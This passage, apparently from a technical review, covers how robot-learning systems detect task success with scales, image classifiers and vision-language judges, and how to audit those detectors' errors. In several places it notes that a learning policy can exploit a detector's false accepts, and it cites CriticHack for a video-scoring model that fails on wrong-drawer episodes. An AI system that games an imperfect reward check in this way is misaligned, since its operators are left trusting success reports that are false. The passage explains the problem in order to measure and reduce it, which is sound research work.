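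Because the scale reads in steps of 5 grams, an empty gripper can register as up to 10 grams. The threshold must be above that, say 12 grams, so that an empty gripper isn't labelled a success. But a 20-gram toy car might also register as only 10 grams and be wrongly rejected. Only objects heavier than 21 grams are certain to pass.

If the robot waits two more seconds for the bin to settle, the error falls to 5 grams. The threshold can then drop to 6 grams, and every object heavier than 10 grams always passes. The toy car now always gets a correct label, but a 3-gram pen cap registers as 0 or 5 grams, so it always gets a false reject. The wait also lengthens a 25-second episode to 27 seconds, so each robot collects about 7% fewer episodes a day.

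### One object or two

A scale can also reveal when a robot has picked up too many objects, provided the software knows what one object weighs. If each object weighs 80 grams, a reading of 160 grams indicates that the robot has picked up two. *Picking Bins Empty* (2026) describes an industrial robot that would benefit from this check. The robot picks parts out of bins that start with 50 identical parts, and its software uses the width of the gripper to decide whether each pick succeeded. The software does not yet detect when the robot picks up several entangled parts. The system also learns from these outcomes which grasp points work best, so it treats an undetected double pick as evidence that the grasp point worked.

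Counting objects by weight is harder when their weights vary. The robot in *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) fills grocery orders that call for an exact number of items, such as four apples. Its hand can hold two or three items at a time, and if it picks up more than the order needs, it drops them back. The robot has a force sensor in its wrist, but weight alone would not always give the correct count, because four 150-gram apples weigh as much as three 200-gram apples.

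Several teams used scales at the 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge, where robots moved assorted products between containers. Amazon gave the teams the weight of each product in advance. The year before, one team's robot had been picking up misidentified items, which left its software with a false record of where items were and led to further failures. *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* (2018) describes the team's fix. After each lift, the software compared the weight removed from the container with the item's expected weight. If the difference was less than 5 grams or less than 10% of the item's weight, the robot kept the item. Otherwise, it dropped the item and recorded a failure.

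This rule catches most double picks but misses some errors with heavy and light items. For a 400-gram box, the tolerance is 40 grams, so a 30-gram packet stuck to the box would pass. For a 4-gram item, even an empty gripper would pass, because a weight change of 0 grams is within the 5-gram tolerance.

The winning robot had scales under both its containers and a pressure switch for its suction cup. Its software needed two sensors to agree on what the robot had picked up. If the weight did not match the item the camera had identified, but matched only one other item in the container, the software changed the identification to that item and carried on. *Cartman* (2017) lists the failures that remained, which are the kind of false accepts to expect when a bin holds mixed objects. The robot sometimes picked up a wrong item that weighed the same as the right one, picked up two items whose combined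 weight matched a third, or dropped an item outside the workspace.

A third team used weight mainly to identify objects. *Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter with Multi-Affordance Grasping* (2017) reports that recognition became nearly perfect when the system also used the objects' known weights. In one round, the robot identified and stored all 20 objects in 32 attempts. All three robots used weight readings to guide their actions during the competition, not as rewards for learning.

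### Weight as a training label

Dex-Net, a grasping project at the University of California, Berkeley, had the equipment to label grasps by weight. In *Learning ambidextrous robot grasping policies* (2019), Mahler, Matl and colleagues mounted the bin on load cells with a resolution of about 5 grams. But in the reported trials, a human operator labeled the grasps. A grasp counted as a success only if the robot moved exactly one object from the bin to a receptacle.

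The scale alone would not have been enough to apply that rule reliably to a mixed pile, because one heavy object can weigh as much as two light ones. Mahler and colleagues tried to remove the operator's labelling errors but warn that some remain. On common household objects, the robot succeeded in 125 of 131 attempts, so each wrong label would shift the success rate by about 0.8 percentage points.

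*Uncertainty-Aware Self-Supervised Target-Mass Grasping of Granular Foods* (Takahashi, Ko and colleagues, 2021) describes a food-packing project at the Japanese company Preferred Networks that trained a robot on weight. The robot was meant to pick up a requested amount of loose food, such as 22 grams of coffee beans. It had a two-finger gripper edged with sponge to stop food from spilling, and it worked between two trays, each on scales with a resolution of 1 gram.

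In each cycle, the robot photographed the tray it was picking from, pushed the gripper 2 cm into the food at a random point, closed it and emptied it over the other tray. The software calculated each pick's mass from the scale readings after the pick and after the drop. When the first tray ran low, the robot started picking from the other one, so nobody had to refill the trays. A cycle took 12.5 seconds. The team collected 1,300 picks each of coffee beans and uncooked rice, which took about four and a half hours of robot time per food.

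The label stored for each pick was its mass in grams, not a 1 or 0 for success or failure. A network learned to predict the mass from a picture of the spot where the gripper would enter the food. To fill an order, the robot considered 900 spots and chose one where the predicted mass was close to the target. Takahashi and colleagues point out that success labels would have required retraining for every new target weight. A 27-gram pick, for example, is a success for a 27-gram order but a failure for a 22-gram one.

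Random picks of coffee came within 10% of the 22-gram target 49% of the time. After training on 1,000 picks, the robot met that tolerance 98% of the time. With only 50 training picks, it succeeded 78% of the time, or 94% when it also used a second network to avoid spots where the predicted mass was likely to be wrong.

The scale's resolution limited how strictly the team could define success. For the 22-gram target, a tolerance of 5% is 1.1 grams, which the team rounded up to 2 grams, or 9%. For a 17-gram target, 5% is 0.85 grams, which they rounded up to 1 gram, or 6%. The robot trained on 1,000 picks was within tolerance 86% of the time for the 22-gram target and 56% for the 17-gram target. At least part of that gap probably comes from the rounding. Calculating the mass from two rounded readings can also introduce an error of up to 1 gram, which is as large as the tolerance for the smaller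 target.

This is good evidence that weight labels can train a real robot, at least for dry food in quantities well above the scale's resolution. The scale would not register the removal of a single coffee bean. The project used supervised learning on random picks, so it does not show how weight labels perform when a policy changes its behaviour to earn a reward.

The delays in the following comparison are rough estimates for a robot arm picking from one bin.

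| | Image subtraction | Weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little or nothing if a camera already faces the bin | A scale under each bin, or a load cell in the wrist |
| Delay per episode | About 5 to 10 seconds for the arm movements and the drop, which also returns the object to the bin | About 1 to 3 seconds for the arm and the reading to settle, with no drop needed |
| Typical false accepts | Objects that roll between photographs, changes in light, the wrong object, two objects instead of one | A wrong object of similar weight, two objects that together weigh as much as one, a gripper pulling up on the bin |
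| Typical false rejects | Small objects, objects the same colour as the bin, objects that stick to the fingers or land outside the bin | Objects lighter than the scale's error, a bin that is still shaking, an arm leaning on the bin |

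## Trained image classifiers as success detectors

A camera or a scale can confirm that an object has left the bin, but many tasks depend on where the object ends up and how it lies. A toy carrot in the wrong section of a divided plate weighs the same as one in the right section and changes about as many pixels. A robot's fingers are empty after it releases a cloth, whether the cloth landed on a cup it was meant to cover or beside it. A badly folded shirt weighs as much as a neatly folded one. People can judge all three results from a photograph, and a neural network can learn to do the same from labelled examples.

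### From labelled images to a reward

The designers first collect images of finished attempts, both successes and failures. The most useful failures are near-misses, such as a carrot lying just beside the plate. If every failure in the training data shows an empty table, the network can classify them all correctly by checking whether the picture contains a carrot, and it will then count a carrot beside the plate as a success.

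For each image, the network outputs a probability p that the attempt succeeded. Let y be 1 if a person labelled the image a success and 0 if not. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$\text{loss} = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

For a successful attempt, the loss is about 0.1 if p is 0.9 and about 2.3 if p is 0.1, so the loss is highest when the classifier is confidently wrong.

The software then turns p into a reward of 1 or 0 by comparing it with a threshold. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, varied the threshold for a small detector that they tested on 6,500 simulated episodes:

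| Threshold | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15.0% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 10.7% |
| 0.7 | 4.4% | 16.9% |

The best threshold depends on how often the robot succeeds. If only 20 of 1,000 episodes are real successes, then at these rates the classifier would wrongly accept about 147 failures at a threshold of 0.3 and about 43 at 0.7. The higher threshold would reject only about two more real successes.

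### How MT-Opt built its detector

The MT-Opt project used a single trained network to detect success in 12 tasks on its seven robot arms. The robots had to lift any object, lift one of seven particular objects, place an object anywhere on a divided plate, or place it in one of the plate's three sections. The network received the images from the end of an episode and a code for the task, and output the probability that the robot had succeeded.

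Before a robot has learned a new task, it has few or no successes to use as examples, so people staged them by filming only the finished result. To show that an object was on the plate, for example, a person moved a plate around with something on it in every frame, then filmed a second video in which the plate was always empty. The cameras recorded five frames a second, so a one-minute video produced 300 labelled moments.

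Filming successes and failures in pairs removes accidental cues. If someone films all the successes in the morning and all the failures in the afternoon, the network can tell them apart by the daylight. If a hand appears only in the successes, the network can learn to detect the hand instead. In MT-Opt, both videos in a pair had the same background and lighting, so the network couldn't use either to tell success from failure. The person then changed the lighting, objects and background and filmed another pair. The filming took about 30 minutes per task.

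The team also searched for successes in stored episodes. A robot told to lift any object sometimes lifts a carrot, and a person can label that episode as an example of lifting a carrot. That label also makes the episode a success for lifting any object and a failure for lifting a banana, so one judgement supplies examples for all eight lifting tasks. During training, the software cropped, rotated and brightened the images and added artificial shadows, so that the network trained on more varied images than the cameras had recorded.

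Kalashnikov and colleagues labelled about 5,000 images per task, or 60,000 for 12 tasks. At five seconds per image, that would take about 83 hours, compared with some 1,100 hours to label all of the project's episodes by hand. The image labelling probably took less than 83 hours, because one decision covered a whole video.

**Extra cameras.** The policy received images from one camera over the robot's shoulder. The detector also received images from two side cameras, which the team added because people looking at a single image often could not tell whether the task had succeeded. An image doesn't record depth, so from over the shoulder, a carrot held 5 cm above a plate can cover the same pixels as a carrot lying on it. A side view shows the gap. The gripper can also hide the place where the object should be.

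If the people labelling the images have to guess, the network learns from their guesses, and a larger network or longer training won't fix that. The side cameras also make it harder for the policy to exploit the classifier, since a failure has to look like a success from three directions. The policy never uses these cameras, so they aren't needed after training. But it sometimes has to learn from a difference between success and failure that its own camera doesn't show.

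**A held-out robot.** The team trained the detector on images from all but one robot, then tested it on images from that robot. The usual test, on a random 20% of the images, gives too high a score because near-identical pictures from the same camera end up in both the training and test sets. On the held-out robot, the detector wrongly accepted at most 2% of the failures recorded for any task. That robot was the same model as the others and part of the same project, so the test is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in a different laboratory.

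During policy training, the robot reached situations nobody had staged, and the lighting and background changed. The team kept labelling images from new episodes and retraining the detector until it was reliable on them. The 5,000 images per task include these later ones.

A learned detector also makes old data useful for new tasks. The episodes recorded for lifting any object contained 11,200 successful lifts of a toy sausage, which a sausage detector could pick out. A policy trained on the shared data lifted the sausage in 39% of attempts. A policy trained on the same successes, but without the failures from other tasks, lifted it in 3%.

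The team then added two tasks, lifting a cloth and covering an object with it, for which the stored data contained no successes. They trained detectors for both tasks. A gripper reading could not have provided the reward for covering an object. They collected about 21,000 attempts at lifting and 9,000 at covering, and the policy reached 92% on lifting and 79% on covering.

### One detector for many tasks

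MT-Opt's detector covers only the tasks in its training data. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du, Konyushkova and colleagues proposed a more general approach, SuccessVQA. It uses a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and outputs text. The model receives a short video and a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" and outputs yes or no. In principle, a new task needs only a new question.

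The team started from Flamingo, a DeepMind model trained on images and text from the web, and trained it further on labelled videos. On a physical robot arm, the six tasks were to insert or remove a small, medium or large gear. People supplied and labelled 101,789 demonstrations. The team compared the general model with six image classifiers, one for each task. It also tested the model and the classifiers with a camera on the other side and with extra objects in view.

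The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes that the detector accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. Each range covers the six tasks:

| Detector | Original camera | Different camera | Extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier per task | 97–99% | 51–86% | 72–94% |
| General model | 82–96% | 76–91% | 82–96% |

The first column makes both detectors look better than they are, because that test included the episodes they had trained on. The second column is more informative. Moving the camera made some of the separate classifiers almost useless, while the general model lost less than 8 percentage points on every task. But the general model needed a large labelled dataset from the same robot, and Du and colleagues warned that its errors needed more study before anyone used it to reward a policy.

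By 2026, commercial models could judge many robot videos without any such extra training. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, compared four of the leading ones with RoboJev, an open detector that Chen trained on about 52,600 robot episodes. The first test used new episodes from a low-cost arm, the SO-101, whose recordings were also in RoboJev's training data. The second used episodes from laboratories and set-ups that were not. The scores are again balanced accuracy:

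| Detector | SO-101 arm (268 episodes) | Other set-ups (459 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |

RoboJev had an advantage because it received ten images plus final views from any other cameras, while the commercial models received four images from one camera. But the robot training brought no benefit on the other set-ups, where the model Chen had started from scored 79.4% with the same images as RoboJev. The commercial models had no special training on the SO-101 and their scores also fell by 14 to 18 points, so the second set of videos is probably harder to judge, whatever a detector has trained on.

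Part of RoboJev's loss may come from the threshold. On the other set-ups, its probabilities were often too low, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 rejected real successes. It still ranked the episodes fairly well. For a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure, the success gets the higher probability 89% of the time. Chen suggests using labelled episodes from the new set-up to choose a new threshold.

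RoboJev's main attraction is its low price. It takes about a quarter of a second per episode, which costs 19 cents of computing per 1,000 episodes. At that rate, labelling all 800,000 MT-Opt episodes would cost about $150, not counting the cost of handling the video files. Chen has not yet tested whether a policy can learn from RoboJev's labels.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) was a wider test and reported lower scores. It tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them physical. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached an average balanced accuracy of 77%. Newer models have since appeared, so this figure understates what is possible now. The test also included five models that other teams had trained specifically to detect robot failures, including RoboReward, a model designed to supply rewards. All five scored below the general models they were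 built from.

Accuracy depended more on the kind of evidence than on the robot. Models did well when the images showed which object had moved. When success depended on contact between parts, as in assembly, no model scored above 60%. The models also tended to accept attempts when the images were unclear. In one case, a model's reasoning trace left unresolved whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its opening, but the model still labelled the attempt a success. False accepts are worse than false rejections for a robot in training, because a policy can exploit them.

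### Google DeepMind's models and automatic evaluation

Google DeepMind treats success detection as a main function of its Gemini Robotics-ER models, which plan a robot's tasks and pass the movements to another model. Graesser and Xu (2026) explain in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that a robot needs success detection to decide whether to retry a step or go on to the next. Version 1.6, released in April, combines several camera views, for example to judge whether a blue pen is in the right holder.

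*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the version released in July, which judges success from video as well as still images so that it can catch spills and slips during the task. It found the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing. Google's developer guide *Video understanding* includes an example prompt for finding when in a video the robot completed the task.

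These scores are useful for a robot deciding when to move on. They don't give the rate of false accepts, which matters most if the answer is used as a reward. The model card from Google DeepMind (2026) lists success detection as an intended use, but for known limitations it refers readers to the card of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer model from the company, but it is a vision-language-action model, which controls the robot's movements.

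Detectors can also score finished policies. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, researchers typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 physical trials each, too few to distinguish them with confidence. AutoEval, a system from 2025, uses a trained success classifier to score policies on real robots automatically. The AutoEval paper compares the system's overall results with human evaluation but does not measure the classifier's errors separately. Those errors can cancel out in the overall results. If a policy succeeds in 50 of 100 trials and the classifier makes five false accepts and five false rejects, the reported success rate is still 50%.

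### PROVE: deciding what to look for first

Asking a model whether a task succeeded leaves it to decide what success means. It may, for example, require a closed cabinet door when the instruction was only to put a cup inside and the door was open from the start. The PROVE system therefore writes down the conditions for success before it looks at the result. It works in four steps:

1. From the instruction alone, a vision-language model lists the physical conditions that must hold at the end.
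2. It sees pictures of the starting scene and the target object, and removes conditions that don't apply.
3. An image generator produces a picture of the finished task, which the model uses to make the conditions more precise, for example about where the object should rest.
4. The model checks the conditions against real images from the last second of the episode, taken at six moments by three cameras.

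The last step does not use the generated picture. When Lyu and colleagues included it, agreement with human labels fell from 96.8% to 90.4%, probably because the picture shows only one of many acceptable results.

PROVE was tested only on episodes from a kitchen simulator called RoboCasa365, not on a physical robot. People labelled 6,500 episodes covering 65 actions. The simulator's own success rules agreed with the human labels 69.1% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol, asked directly, agreed 86.1% of the time. PROVE agreed 96.8% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. When a second person relabelled 1,000 of the episodes, their labels matched the first person's on 95.4%.

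PROVE made 206 errors: it accepted 160 failures (5.8% of all failures) and rejected 46 successes (1.2% of all successes). Of these errors, 157 involved switching on an appliance, such as a kettle or microwave, or closing something completely, such as a fridge door. The average over 65 actions therefore overstates how reliable PROVE would be for a robot learning only to close fridges.

The choice of detector also changed the policies' ranking. RLDX-1 had the second-highest success rate of four policies under the simulator's rules, at 70%, but the lowest under PROVE, at 40%. Reviewers who didn't know either label watched all 8,677 episodes, across the four policies, on which the two methods disagreed, and agreed with PROVE in 95% of them.

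PROVE takes about ten seconds per episode, so the team trained a smaller detector, PROVE-Lite (the one in the threshold table above), to reproduce its labels in about a quarter of a second. In simulated training on 15 tasks, PROVE-Lite's success labels raised a policy's success rate from 50.2% to 54.6%, compared with 52.0% when the simulator's rules supplied the reward. PROVE was also used to measure these success rates, and because PROVE-Lite was trained on PROVE's labels, the two may make the same mistakes.

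On a physical robot, PROVE would also need another way to get its picture of the target object, because the team used simulator data to locate the object and crop the image. They suggest an object detector or a photograph but have not tried either.

### Errors that keep coming back

**Hidden objects.** More cameras help only if the detector combines their views. In one FailBench episode with a physical robot, the gripper never closed on a bunch of grapes. From one camera the grapes seemed to be between the fingers, but two others showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and labelled the attempt a success.

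Sometimes no camera view shows clearly whether the robot succeeded. For one of Chen's tests, a person labelled 200 videos from public robot datasets and could not clearly decide on 65 of them. RoboJev was right on 93% of the videos, but only the other 135 were counted. A detector used for rewards also has to give the unclear episodes a 1 or a 0, unless the software discards them.

A final image can't show whether a robot spilled some water and then covered the puddle, or which way it turned a knob. In one PROVE example, the instruction was to lower the heat under a kettle. The robot turned the heat up, but the knob was still within the low range, so the simulator's rule recorded a success. Only a comparison with the knob's starting position revealed the mistake.

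When RoboJev received only the final images from the other set-ups, its chance of ranking a random success above a random failure dropped from 89% to 78%. Sampling more frames helps but leaves gaps. Ten evenly spaced frames from a one-minute episode are almost seven seconds apart, so a kettle light that is lit for three seconds can come on and go off between two frames. MT-Opt avoided the problem by choosing only tasks that a person could judge from the final image.

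**Millimetre gaps.** The images in PROVE's tests were 256 pixels wide. If an image shows a scene one metre across, each pixel covers about 4 mm, so a fridge door left 3 mm open differs from a closed one by less than a pixel. More pixels, a closer camera or a different sensor, such as a contact switch on the door, would help.

Cropping an image can focus a model on the part that matters. Navasardyan and colleagues had one model mark that part and gave a second model only the crop. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Cropping corrected 223 wrong answers but made 160 right ones wrong, and accuracy on assembly reached only 59%. Four of the 14 sources also contain force or sound recordings, which might show whether two parts touched, but the models received only images.

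**The wrong object.** Mistaking one object for another did extra damage in MT-Opt because the project shared episodes between tasks. If the detector mistook a banana for a carrot, the policy received an episode of lifting a banana as an example of how to lift a carrot. The team therefore trained the detector using successes at one lifting task as examples of failure at the others. Recent general models seem to make this error less often. Navasardyan and colleagues looked through a small sample of errors, and their impression was that models mostly detected a wrong object or colour but mostly missed slipped grasps and empty grippers.

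**Changed lighting.** A change in lighting can cause a detector to make errors even if the policy hasn't changed. Robots that run overnight may work under lamps after a detector has learned mainly from daytime images, and a shadow across a plate can look like an object on it. Du and colleagues moved the camera and added objects but did not test lighting separately, so their results only suggest how a classifier trained in one setting might handle new lighting. The MT-Opt team prepared for such changes by varying the lights between pairs of videos and adding artificial shadows, but still had to label new images when the light in the workspace changed.

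## Measuring a detector's errors and what they do to learning

The only way to find out how often a detector is wrong is to compare a sample of its labels with what really happened. This is called an audit, and it is needed whether the detector reads a sensor or grades images.

### How to audit a detector

An audit has four steps:

1. Draw one random sample from the episodes the detector accepted and another from those it rejected.
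2. Shuffle the samples together and have people label every episode without seeing the detector's label. They should have better evidence than the detector, such as video from several angles.
3. Count the wrong labels in each sample and scale the counts up to all the episodes.
4. Repeat the calculation for each object and each robot.

Suppose a robot has made 10,000 attempts and the detector accepted 1,000 of them. A random sample of 400 attempts would contain only about 40 accepted ones, too few to reveal much about false accepts. The team therefore inspects 200 accepted and 200 rejected episodes. It finds that 20 of the accepted ones were failures (10%) and 2 of the rejected ones were successes (1%). Scaled up to all 10,000 attempts, that gives:

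| | Real successes | Real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Rejected (9,000) | 90 | 8,910 |

The false-accept rate is the share of real failures that the detector accepts, here 100 of 9,010, or 1.1%. The false-reject rate is the share of real successes that it rejects, here 90 of 990, or 9.1%. These rates are easy to confuse with the shares of wrong labels in the two samples. In this example, 10% of the accepted episodes are failures, although the detector accepts only 1.1% of failures.

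People label without seeing the detector's answer because they may otherwise agree with it when the video is unclear. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes SimAudit, a tool that looks for faulty success rules in simulated robot tasks. Two annotators confirmed every fault it reported, but they could see the rule's verdict while judging, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had labelled blind.

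Breaking the results down can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in the average. For *Hippo* (2026), a project on web-browsing software agents, two people audited an automatic judge on 200 episodes, 40 from each of five websites, split evenly between the judge's two labels. The judge matched the human labels in 94.3% of the clear cases, including all of those on the shopping site but only 84.6% of those on the map site. A grasp detector could be similarly weak on one object, or on one robot with a badly aimed camera.

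The two people in that audit agreed on 195 of the 200 episodes. Labelling mistakes limit how small a detector error an audit can measure. If labellers mistake 2% of real successes for failures, even a perfect detector will appear to have accepted some failures. Adding a second labeller and rechecking the disputed videos reduces this problem.

### When an audit finds no errors

If a detector's labels are wrong with probability e, the chance that n independently chosen labels are all correct is $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper bound on e is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

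$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small e, the logarithm of 1 − e is about −e. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If people inspect 300 accepted episodes and find no failures, up to about 1% of the accepted episodes could be failures. To put the same bound on the false-accept rate, people have to inspect 300 real failures and find that the detector accepted none of them.

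Labeling 300 episodes at five seconds each takes 25 minutes. But if those episodes cover ten objects equally, each object has only 30, and the bound for each is 10%. Lowering the bound to 1% for every object would take 3,000 labels, or just over four hours.

In the SimAudit project, a visual review discarded about two-thirds of 183 suspected faults. The annotators checked 50 of the discarded cases and found no real faults, so by the rule, up to 6% of the discarded cases could still have been real faults. The exact bound is a little lower because 50 is a large part of the roughly 120 discarded cases.

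Audits of robot detectors are often small. *VLAW* (2026) compared two ways of turning a vision-language model's output into a success label on 40 hand-labelled episodes. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate success classifier for each of four physical robot tasks and held out 15 episodes per task for testing. Even if a classifier made no errors on its 15 episodes, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate would be about 18%.

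The rule also assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble the ones the detector will label later. A hundred frames from one grasp therefore count as one case, and an audit of last week's policy doesn't bound the detector's errors on a policy that has since learned to grasp differently.

### Why accepted episodes can be wrong so often

The base rate determines how much a given false-accept rate contaminates the accepted episodes. If p is the base rate, f the false-accept rate and m the false-reject rate, then

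$$\text{share of accepted episodes that are failures} = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + p(1-m)}$$

Kalashnikov and colleagues tested MT-Opt's success detector on labelled data from a robot held out of the detector's training. For the task of lifting any object, the data contained 7,395 successes and 8,672 failures. The detector accepted 99% of the successes, or about 7,321, and 2% of the failures, or about 173. So about 2% of the accepted episodes were failures.

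For lifting the banana, the detector's false-accept rate was only 1%, but failures outnumbered successes 5,745 to 510. The detector accepted about 57 failures and 500 successes, so about 10% of the accepted episodes were failures. Its success labels for this task were wrong more than four times as often, although its false-accept rate was half as high.

The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, which matters when successes are rare. A rate of 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. The last column shows the results that this rounding allows:

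| Task | Base rate | Published false-accept rate | Failures among accepted episodes | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift any object | 46% | 2% | 2% | 2–3% |
| Lift carrot | 14% | 1% | 6% | 3–8% |
| Lift banana | 8% | 1% | 10% | 5–15% |
| Lift bottle | 7% | 1% | 13% | 7–18% |
| Lift milk | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0–18% |

For the toy milk, the published rate of 0% could still mean about 31 false accepts among 6,314 failures. The detector accepted only about 147 real successes, so those 31 would be 18% of everything it accepted.

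These base rates describe the labelled test data. A policy that has just started on a task may succeed less often, so more of the accepted episodes would be failures. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) warns that a reward classifier can reach 95% precision before training (95% of the examples it accepts are successes) and still make many errors once the robot is learning. The change in base rate alone could explain many of the false accepts. Suppose half of the examples in the test before training were successes and the classifier accepted all of them. A precision of 95% then implies a false-accept rate of 5.3%. If the robot starts out succeeding in 5% of its attempts, the same classifier's precision drops to 50%.

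MT-Opt's training procedure gave false accepts extra weight because it kept a constant ratio of accepted to rejected episodes for each task in every batch of training data. If that ratio was one to one, false accepts made up about 5% of the training data for lifting the banana, compared with 0.9% of the test episodes. Even so, this balancing, together with balancing the amount of data per task, raised average success over the 12 tasks from 46% to 58%.

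### What QT-Opt's audit left out

For QT-Opt, Kalashnikov and colleagues audited 28 grasps, all of which the image test had rejected. Three had really succeeded, so 11% of those labels were wrong. The false-reject rate was much lower. If the 28 were all the rejected grasps among the 714 test grasps, 689 grasps really succeeded and the image test rejected 3 of them, or 0.4%.

The paper reports no similar audit of the 686 grasps that the test accepted. If 1% of them, about 7, were failures, they would outnumber the 3 missed successes, and the true success rate would be 95.5% instead of the 96.5% it would be if every accepted grasp was a success. Even if the team had inspected 100 accepted grasps and found no failures, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to 3% among accepted grasps. That is about 21 failures, which would lower the true success rate to 93.6%.

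The finding that QT-Opt learned to grasp well still stands. Kalashnikov and colleagues also concluded from the audit that their algorithm can train a very good policy despite a little noise in the reward, but the audit supports this only for false rejects.

### From true success to measured success

A detector accepts a share 1 − m of the successes and a share f of the failures. The measured success rate q is therefore

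$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f = f + p(1-m-f)$$

A policy that always fails still scores f, and each additional point of true success adds 1 − m − f points to the score. As long as m and f are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, the detector ranks the policies correctly, but the gaps between their scores are smaller than the true gaps. With m at 5% and f at 10%, a true difference of 10 points shows up as 8.5.

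If m and f add up to 1, the label carries no information about success. If they add up to more than 1, the ranking is reversed. The quantity 1 − m − f is called Youden's J.

Liu and colleagues tested one of their classifiers on 500 simulated episodes whose outcomes they knew. It rejected 8 of 276 successes (2.9%) and accepted 24 of 224 failures (10.7%). The formula gives

0.552 × 0.971 + 0.448 × 0.107 = 0.584

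The classifier measured a success rate of 58.4% when the true rate was 55.2%. It mislabelled 6.4% of the episodes, but the measured rate was off by only 3.2 percentage points because false positives and false negatives partly cancelled out.

The size and direction of the bias depend on the policy's true success rate. With the same error rates, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would score about 19%, and one that succeeds 95% of the time would score about 93%, so the measured improvement during training would be smaller than the real one.

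If an audit has measured both error rates, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true success rate:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers, together with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the audit. The interval matters most when J is small. If J is 0.45, a 2-point error in the measured rate becomes an error of more than 4 points in the corrected rate.

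### When error rates depend on the policy

The ranking is reliable only if the error rates are the same for all the policies. Suppose a gripper-closure check scores two policies. Policy A usually fails by closing on nothing, which the check detects. Policy B often fails by pinching the rim of the bin, which the check registers as a grasped object.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 60% |
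| False-accept rate | 1% | 50% |
| False-reject rate | 5% | 5% |
| Measured success rate | 76.2% | 77.0% |

B gets the higher score although it succeeds much less often. If the team audits each policy separately, the correction recovers the true success rates of 80% for A and 60% for B. If the team audits only A and applies A's error rates to both, B's corrected rate is 81%, and B still appears better.

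In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real data. Automatic judges graded two language models' answers to biology questions. One judge's J was 0.18 for the first model's answers and 0.53 for the second's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates gave high confidence that the worse model was better.

A success check can also wrongly accept a larger share of one robot policy's failures than another's, even if neither policy was trained against that check. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* rescored four published policies on the same simulated episodes with corrected success rules. Success rates fell from about 93–94% to 90–91% for the two stronger policies, and from 65–68% to 62–66% for the two weaker ones. The drops were all about 3 points, but the stronger policies had far fewer failures. The published figures therefore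 imply that the original rules had accepted roughly a third of the stronger policies' failures and a tenth of the weaker ones'. Perhaps strong policies fail mostly by near-misses, which are harder to tell from successes.

The corrected rules did not change the order of those four policies, because the strong and weak pairs were about 25 points apart and the policies within each pair had similar error rates. In the kitchen simulations used to test PROVE, changing the detector moved one policy from second place to last.

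MT-Opt's detector shows the same dependence when it judges real images. For lifting the milk, its false-accept rate was 0% on episodes recorded for that task but 9% on the outcomes of other tasks. The rate could therefore be much higher than 0% for a policy that often picked up the wrong object.

An overall accuracy score can hide such a problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer, a published model that scores robot videos, on a simulated robot told to open the middle one of several drawers. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer episodes were only about a sixth of the failures, so the overall figure mostly reflected the other failures, for which Robometer scored the success higher about 91% of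 the time (calculated from the other figures).

Robometer's developers recommend ending an episode as a success once the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In another set of drawer episodes, this test accepted 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-drawer failures. For a policy that fails only by opening the wrong drawer, J would be 0.73 − 0.89 = −0.16, so its measured success rate would fall as it opened the right drawer more often.

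### How random errors slow learning

During training, the algorithm compares the average rewards of different behaviours, so the same formula applies. If errors occur at random and J is positive, the best behaviour still earns the highest average reward. But the errors make differences in average reward harder to detect, and when successes are rare, false accepts do this more than false rejects.

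Suppose a change in behaviour raises true success from 2% to 4%. The table shows roughly how many episodes of each behaviour the robot needs before the expected difference in reward equals two standard errors:

| Detector | Episodes of each behaviour |
|---|---|
| No errors | 580 |
| Rejects 10% of successes at random | 650 |
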